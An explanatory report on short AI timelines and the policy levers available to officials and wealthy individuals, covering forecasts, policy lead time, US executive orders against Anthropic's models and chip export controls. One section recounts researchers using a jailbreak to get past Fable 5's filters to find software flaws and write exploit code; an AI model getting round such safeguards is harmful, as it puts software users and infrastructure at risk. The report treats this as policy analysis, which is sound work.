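# What Officials and Wealthy Individuals Can Do Through Policy When AI Timelines Are Short

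## Short timelines, and how long a policy takes to work

AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most scientific research without people. People with short timelines think transformative or dangerously capable AI is likely within about one to five years. Their fears range from misuse, such as in cyberattacks, to a loss of human control over the systems. Many also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build more capable ones with little human involvement. Governments can slow or redirect AI development, and private citizens can press them to do so. But laws, orders and treaties take time to work, and they are of little use if they start working only after the event they were meant to prevent.

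In 2021 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, asked what someone with a great deal of money or power should do if they came to believe that AI timelines were very short. The contributor defined a great deal of money as $1 billion or more, and very short timelines as at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within two years.

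Under that second definition, somebody at exactly 10% thinks the two years will most likely pass without catastrophe, but wants to act anyway. So any answer has to be tolerable in the nine cases out of ten where the disaster does not happen in that time. In 2021 this was a thought experiment for nearly everyone, but it is less of one now. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. The forum's 10% covered two years rather than ten.

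### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the median date at mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland, each about a year and a half earlier than his forecast three months before. (A median is the date a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.) In August the group shortened its timelines only slightly.

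In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. If a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, an automated coder is unlikely to arrive as late as 2030, so the April dates now look out of date. The new forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, so they estimate the time available if policy does nothing to slow it.

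METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did most to change the group's mind. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. It found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

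This argument relies heavily on one report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how that evidence supports the conclusion. METR concedes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the published evidence is also weak. For example, staff said in informal polls and interviews with METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

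Records of ordinary work also directly challenge forecasts of short timelines. Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this benchmark with data on how Google and OpenAI use AI internally. At 80% success, the tasks last about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The benchmark trend would predict tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

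A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo uses. Naam grants that exponential growth closes such gaps. Naam's main argument is that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's real-work figure grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but if the slow rate persists, the 2027 dates are far too early. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Both could be partly right, since companies spend on much besides training.

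Crowd forecasts are later, though the exact figures are uncertain. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, one copy of the question list from July 2026 shows a median of September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Another reading from the same month shows August 2028 and October 2032. Both dates for the first general system are earlier than the median from October 2025, when the question that Anthony (2020) posed in *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median answer of June 2033 and a displayed range from October 2028 to June 2045.

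Then there is 2050. That is the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. The figure comes with conditions that quotations often drop:

- The system must be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.
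- It must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Most of the survey's own panellists must agree that such a system exists.
- The date applies only if this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%.

The same experts put a 25% probability on a date by 2039 and 25% on one after 2065. An AI system could transform AI research years before it met this definition, so part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the dates refer to different events. The rest is disagreement among forecasters who have thought hard about AI and still differ by decades.

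Forecasters' track record somewhat favours the shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Company leaders are moving their dates closer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years off and now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. But 18 months of predictions are weak evidence about the next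 ten years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, treats AGI before 2030 as within the range of expert opinion and no forecast as especially reliable, which seems fair. Anyone choosing a policy therefore has to do so without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### How companies make a frontier model, and where a government can step in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, the latest in early December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Making a frontier model takes skilled people, data and, above all, compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Because there are so few suppliers, a government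 can affect many buyers at once. It usually does this through export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person.

The chips go into data centres. A large data centre holds hundreds of thousands of them and draws as much electricity as a city. It needs land, permits and a grid connection, and it is hard to hide. A government can attach conditions to the permits, require the owner to report large customers, or send inspectors.

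The next stage is training, which adjusts a model's weights step by step. The weights are the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Later it practises tasks such as programming, and training reinforces whatever led to success. A large run takes weeks or months. At this stage, a government can impose duties on runs above a certain size (a compute threshold), or introduce licensing, which forbids an activity such as training or releasing a frontier model without prior official approval.

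After training, the company tests the model, uses it internally and usually releases it, either as a service on servers it controls or by publishing the weights. A government can order a company to switch off a service, but it can't reliably withdraw published weights, because anyone may have copied them. According to Axios, the US has a voluntary review that can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but no mandatory national framework. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline.

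Rules most easily miss AI models at the stage of internal use. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased. The Indian Express lists three of them, with training runs that finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered any of them, although they were already speeding up the development of their successors.

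### The five parts of lead time

Lead time is the time from the decision to pursue a measure until it changes what AI developers do. It has five parts.

*Deciding* lasts from when someone sets out to pursue the measure until the people with the power to adopt it agree. *Drafting* turns the agreement into a text precise enough to enforce. *Gaining legal force* covers votes, signatures and any further rules an agency must write before the duty binds anyone. *Compliance* is the time developers need, or the law allows them, to do what the measure requires, such as hiring staff, installing equipment or submitting to tests. *Effect* is the wait until developers behave differently, which can be zero, because companies sometimes change plans in anticipation of a rule, or endless, if they file the paperwork and carry on as before.

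News coverage tends to focus on the vote, which is only one moment in the third part. In a hypothetical country, a minister decides on 1 January 2027 that outside inspectors must approve a developer's security before it trains a frontier model.

| Part | What happens in the example | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The cabinet agrees by the end of January | 1 |
| Drafting | Lawyers finish the bill by the end of February | 1 |
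| Gaining legal force | Parliament passes the bill by the end of March, and the regulator takes until the end of November to write the security standard | 9 |
| Compliance | Developers have until the end of May 2028 to prepare | 6 |
| Effect | The duty covers only new training runs; the leading developer started one in April 2028 and begins its next in October | 4 |

Parliament acted within three months, which is unusually fast, but it took 21 months for the law to change what the leading developer did. If a superhuman AI researcher had arrived at the end of 2027, the first inspection would have come nine months too late. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, the delay hardly matters, and the regulator might have done better to spend longer on the standard.

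Most of the delay in the example comes from the wording of the act. If the act itself had contained the security standard and covered runs already under way, it would have taken effect after nine months, without the eight months of rule-writing and the four months of waiting for a new run. Passing the act faster could not have saved as much time. But legislators would have had to write a technical standard in a hurry, with no round of comments to catch mistakes, and the law would have interrupted work that a company began lawfully.

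Existing powers can cut the third part almost to nothing, as the Commerce Department's action in June suggests. For new law, the first part is often the worst. Axios attributes the lack of a US framework partly to slow politics and partly to disagreement in Washington over how far rules should go, given the fear of handicapping American companies against China. In the invented country, that argument took one month.

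### An official and a billionaire

Money and power, which the forum question grouped together, affect policy in different ways. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, distinguishes the levers an actor holds from the pathways by which others can influence whether and how that actor uses them. In public policy, officials hold levers, while wealthy private individuals have only pathways to influence those who do.

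A minister or agency head can use only the powers that the law gives the office. Courts can strike down actions that exceed those powers, and a superior can overrule or dismiss the official. Junior officials have much less authority. One in a commerce ministry may draft an export control but never be able to sign one. But because junior officials work inside the process, they can save weeks by having a draft ready or giving an early warning.

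A billionaire can start spending tomorrow without asking a superior, but cannot lawfully buy the authority to forbid a training run or give a policy legal force. They can pay for research and campaigns, argue with the people who decide, bring allies together, and build what a policy will need, such as a testing laboratory or a team that can draft law. Private money mainly shortens the time spent deciding on a policy and drafting it. It can also shorten compliance, if the inspectors and their tools exist before the law requires them.

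METR is a private body with no legal power, but its work at Anthropic produced the evidence that led a prominent group of forecasters to move their forecast to 2027. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decided how much of that evidence the public could see. An official with a statutory right to demand documents would not have needed the company's consent, but a legislature would first have had to pass the statute.

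## Orders the executive can give under existing law

A government can act fastest by using powers its legislature has already granted. In the United States, the president and department heads can give companies orders under laws on exports, defence production, emergencies and government purchasing. Congress did not write these laws for frontier models, so officials have to interpret them broadly, and companies can argue in court that the interpretation goes too far. The best-documented example is the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline.

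### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, in the second week of June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters passed risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those filters removed and went to a small group of security experts and infrastructure providers, according to The Indian Express. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's filters and used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them.

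According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person, meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

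Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

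Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on the one company that receives it. Ordinarily the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, would publish a proposed rule and take comments. An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without either step. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

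The order therefore had almost no lead time. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, says the shutdown came within 24 hours of the corporate complaint. Even if officials had been worrying since the launch, they took only days to decide, and the order then gained legal force, was obeyed and had its effect in one evening. By comparison, the hypothetical law on developers' security needed 21 months.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the one for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew both requirements, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

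The two sides never agreed on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It called the order disproportionate, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people and that the same standard would halt essentially every new frontier release. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

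Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a better filter, which blocks this jailbreak more than 99% of the time. That fits both Anthropic's claim that the problem was narrow and the government's claim that Anthropic could have fixed it and needed pressure to do it.

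### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

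The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, calls this use of the provisions novel. Commerce appears never to have treated an AI model itself as controlled technology before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, covered only model weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it. The second ground concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered foreign persons of every nationality, whatever their purpose.

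It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and users only send questions and receive answers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

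Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department, nevertheless finds the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology, and sending them to a foreigner might count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick put export controls on the models and never mentioned individual answers.

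Commerce could also argue that access to a model gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But under the existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a machine runs, is not an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model may not be an export even though it makes distillation possible.

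The procedure is also open to question. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirements a week later, after the order had kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days on a legal theory that might have failed in court.

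A second letter might achieve less than the first. Fable 5 became unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a developer that builds nationality checks in advance could keep serving American customers. An export order also does little about internal use, because American staff can keep working with the model. Barring a developer's foreign researchers from the model might slow the work considerably, but Rozenshtein points out that some of them may be needed to fix the fault.

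### Emergency and defence-production powers

LawAI, a legal research institute, surveyed the alternatives in a memo called *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It concluded that the executive could not build a complete system for tracking and licensing AI without new legislation, but that several existing powers could do part of the job.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Weak point in court |
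|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Risk that an item reaches a prohibited user or use abroad | Hours in the Anthropic case | Remote use may not be an export |
| Defense Production Act: demand for information | A national defence need | About three months in 2023–24 | Open-ended reporting in peacetime is unusual |
| Defense Production Act: priorities and allocations | A national defence need | Fast for a single order; slow if it needs new regulations | Little precedent for restricting an industry |
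| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Can be immediate | Exemption for informational materials |
| Purchasing terms | A company wants government business | As fast as officials can renegotiate contracts | Punishing a company for its speech |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | A finding that a supplier could compromise government systems | Days to designate, 180 days to remove products | How much hostile intent the statute requires |

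The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, but the administration was still using the Act in October 2026, when it announced $150 million for petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Anyone planning to rely on the Act should check its current expiry date.

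The Defense Production Act has been used directly on frontier models once, to require developers to report to the government. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies developing powerful general-purpose models report on training, the security of their weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. LawAI traces this duty mainly to section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". By 29 January 2024 Commerce was requiring reports. The duty lasted just under a year, until President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

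Critics said the Defense Production Act was about production and could not support restrictions. That argument is legally dubious, according to a LawAI analysis, and a duty to report restricts nothing anyway. A stronger objection is that officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries, whereas Biden's order required continuing reports. For someone with short timelines, the reporting power is still among the most useful in the Act. It can cover unreleased models, and officials could use it to obtain evidence of the kind METR saw only with Anthropic's permission.

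Title I of the Act could in theory allow much stronger measures. Officials can require a company to fill government orders before private ones, and the president can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. LawAI describes how a government might allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet licensing conditions, or order developers that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models, but it thinks this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priority power for its traditional purpose of getting supplies made sooner, in this case masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies.

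Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, officials can offer subsidies, loans and purchase commitments, and can attach safety conditions to them. The president must personally make the required findings, and officials gain influence only over projects that need the money. New capacity also takes time to build. Tom Kloza, an energy adviser, told CBS News that refineries take months to bring units back into service. Building a chip factory or a secure data centre would hardly be quicker.

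Section 708 of the Act, which gets less attention, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval. It also gives them a defence against antitrust suits over anything they do under the agreement. Rivals that agreed to hold back a product would normally risk such a suit. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, pause together, or coordinate how fast they increase the size of training runs. Because these agreements are voluntary, section 708 can't restrain an unwilling company, but it could remove a legal obstacle for companies that would slow down if their competitors did.

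Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury uses the Act for sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so applying the Act to remote access is less of a stretch than applying export law. Harvard Law Review nevertheless considers the Act an even weaker legal basis than export law for an order like Lutnick's. The Berman Amendment, a clause in the Act, bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Act also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. Because it depends on a foreign interest, it is a poor tool for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States for its own use.

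### Purchasing terms and the Pentagon's blacklist

The executive can also set terms as a customer. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense), ordered that every department contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

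On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to his demands. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

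Hegseth used these powers to remove safeguards, but an administration with other aims could use its contracts to require them, for instance by buying only models that outside experts have tested. The government can set purchasing terms without a new statute, and the court confirmed that the department may choose its suppliers freely. But these terms bind only companies that want the business, and Anthropic's refusal shows that even a large contract may not be enough to make a company accept them.

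The designation rested on two statutes, with different results in court. One, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In August the California court set aside the designation under that section, finding that Anthropic did not meet the definition, that officials had retaliated against it for criticising them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had been under a preliminary injunction for more than five months, according to MeriTalk, so that designation had little time to operate freely.

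Section 4713 of Title 41 has broader wording, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Hegseth's use of the section 2–1. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even if Anthropic meant well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, given the verbs around it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that under the majority's reading, a software supplier could be a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

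The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motives. The California judge found retaliation for public criticism, while the Washington majority found an ordinary contract dispute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Defense Department work, but it can't bar Anthropic from the whole government on this basis.

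### What the voluntary undertakings oblige anyone to do

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, Trump issued an executive order that relied on cooperation. Developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its binding requirements apply to federal agencies, which had to set up the framework. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the framework covers.

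A developer can lawfully decline to take part in the voluntary framework, but it now has to consider what Commerce might do next. Spencer Fane considers the framework coercive in practice. In July Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers now understand that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose maker ignores the order. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, without a second letter. This is the best evidence that a directive to one company can influence others.

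Anthropic also made commitments to get the licence requirement on its models lifted. It agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised the government pre-release access to its frontier models and dedicated compute for joint research. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The full terms are not public. Commerce set no criteria for reimposing controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

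The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker because its signatories have no legal duty to keep it, though Trump described it as morally binding. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's usefulness depends on what the auditors may see and whether anyone acts on their findings. If an auditor reported a dangerous internal model, an official would still need some other power to stop the work.

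### The case for directives and the case against

Speed is the main argument for directives, and it is a strong one when timelines are very short. An official with an existing power can act on the evidence available that day and adjust the order as more comes in. Directives are also easy to reverse, which is partly an advantage. If the official was wrong about the danger, losing a service for two or three weeks is tolerable, while a statute based on the same error could last for years.

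The June directive, though, applied to only one company, and other models could reproduce the results that had prompted it. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. Holding back one developer while its rivals continue may do little for safety and can give them the lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though the United States can regulate AI better at home. Their objection matters less if the aim is only to delay a particular release.

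Officials' actions may also make developers less willing to cooperate. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and lost the model anyway. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government has a kill switch every time somebody reports a flaw, since every complex program has flaws. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration. Both criticisms are largely about the lack of a standard. Officials could address them by publishing, in advance, the capabilities that would lead to an order and the tests that would end it. BIS could do some of this with a published control on defined technical parameters, as Mayer Brown suggests, without waiting for Congress.

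Political misuse is harder to prevent. There was reason to suspect it in June, since Anthropic was already suing the administration and Hegseth greeted the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. This does not prove the order was political, and Amazon's findings gave officials something concrete to act on. But the California court found that officials had used a different power only months earlier to punish Anthropic for criticising them. Spending under the Defense Production Act raises the same suspicion. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists a gas pipeline among the recipients, and Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries. An official who stretches a power to stop a dangerous model also leaves that broader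 power to successors, who may use it against companies that have annoyed them.

Congress could reduce that risk by giving the executive an explicit power to issue directives, with a standard of evidence and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to do this, and the FRONTIER Act, a licensing bill, includes an emergency-order power. Until such a law exists, directives are suited to a danger from one identifiable model that the developer can fix in weeks. If the danger came from several developers at once, officials would have to send them all orders on the same day, under the same criteria, and expect some of the orders to fail in court.

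## Export controls on AI chips

The June order against Fable 5 stopped people from using a model that Anthropic had already built. Export controls on chips act earlier, by limiting how much compute a foreign developer can acquire for its next model. The United States has used them mainly against China since October 2022. The controls don't limit American developers, so they only indirectly help someone who fears that an American company will lose control of its own systems. If Chinese developers are further behind, American companies and officials have more time to be careful before anyone overtakes them.

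### The supply chain

AI chips depend on a few memory makers as well as on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Packaging companies join the processor to the memory, and other companies build the packaged chips into servers.

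A newcomer can't quickly replace any of these companies. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and they took decades to develop. The Dutch government could therefore interrupt the world's supply of advanced chipmaking machines by refusing export licences, and Taiwan and South Korea have similar power over processors and memory.

The United States can restrict goods made in all these places through the foreign direct product rule, which can require a US licence for an item made abroad if American technology or equipment helped to make it. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule can cover chips that never enter the United States. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how Commerce extended its controls on foreign-made goods in December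 2024 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment.

### How a control works, from the list to the penalty

Commerce first lists an item by its technical properties. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so their TPP is about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area so that a designer can't escape the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

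Companies can still export a listed item, but they need a licence for certain destinations, uses or customers. Whether they need one can depend on where the customer is headquartered as well as where it is located. BIS and other departments review each application and may refuse it, approve it or attach conditions.

Before shipping, the exporter has to find out who will use the chips and for what. Refusing to ask is no defence, because export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also inspect the site after delivery. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also requires chip factories and packagers to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips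 unless they have grounds to think otherwise, such as an order from an approved designer. Without this rule, a front company could order restricted chips straight from a factory.

If a company breaks the rules, BIS can fine it and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. BIS can also add a foreign company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send that company controlled American goods, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

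### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the top importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. This appeared to be legal, since the chips stayed outside China.

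An interim final rule on such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can enforce an interim final rule at once and take comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

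Under the rule's main test, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

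Training a frontier model takes far more than 750 chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would need nearly 11 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Spreading the work over several sites doesn't help, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that operate as one system. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power at many unconnected sites, which would be of little use for training one large model but could be enough to run finished models.

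According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters must also obtain information about the data centre's customers and who owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use. The restriction also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they are training models for a Chinese company. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, is exempt if the company files a report.

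The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that switches installed chips to serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a new authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that centres already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

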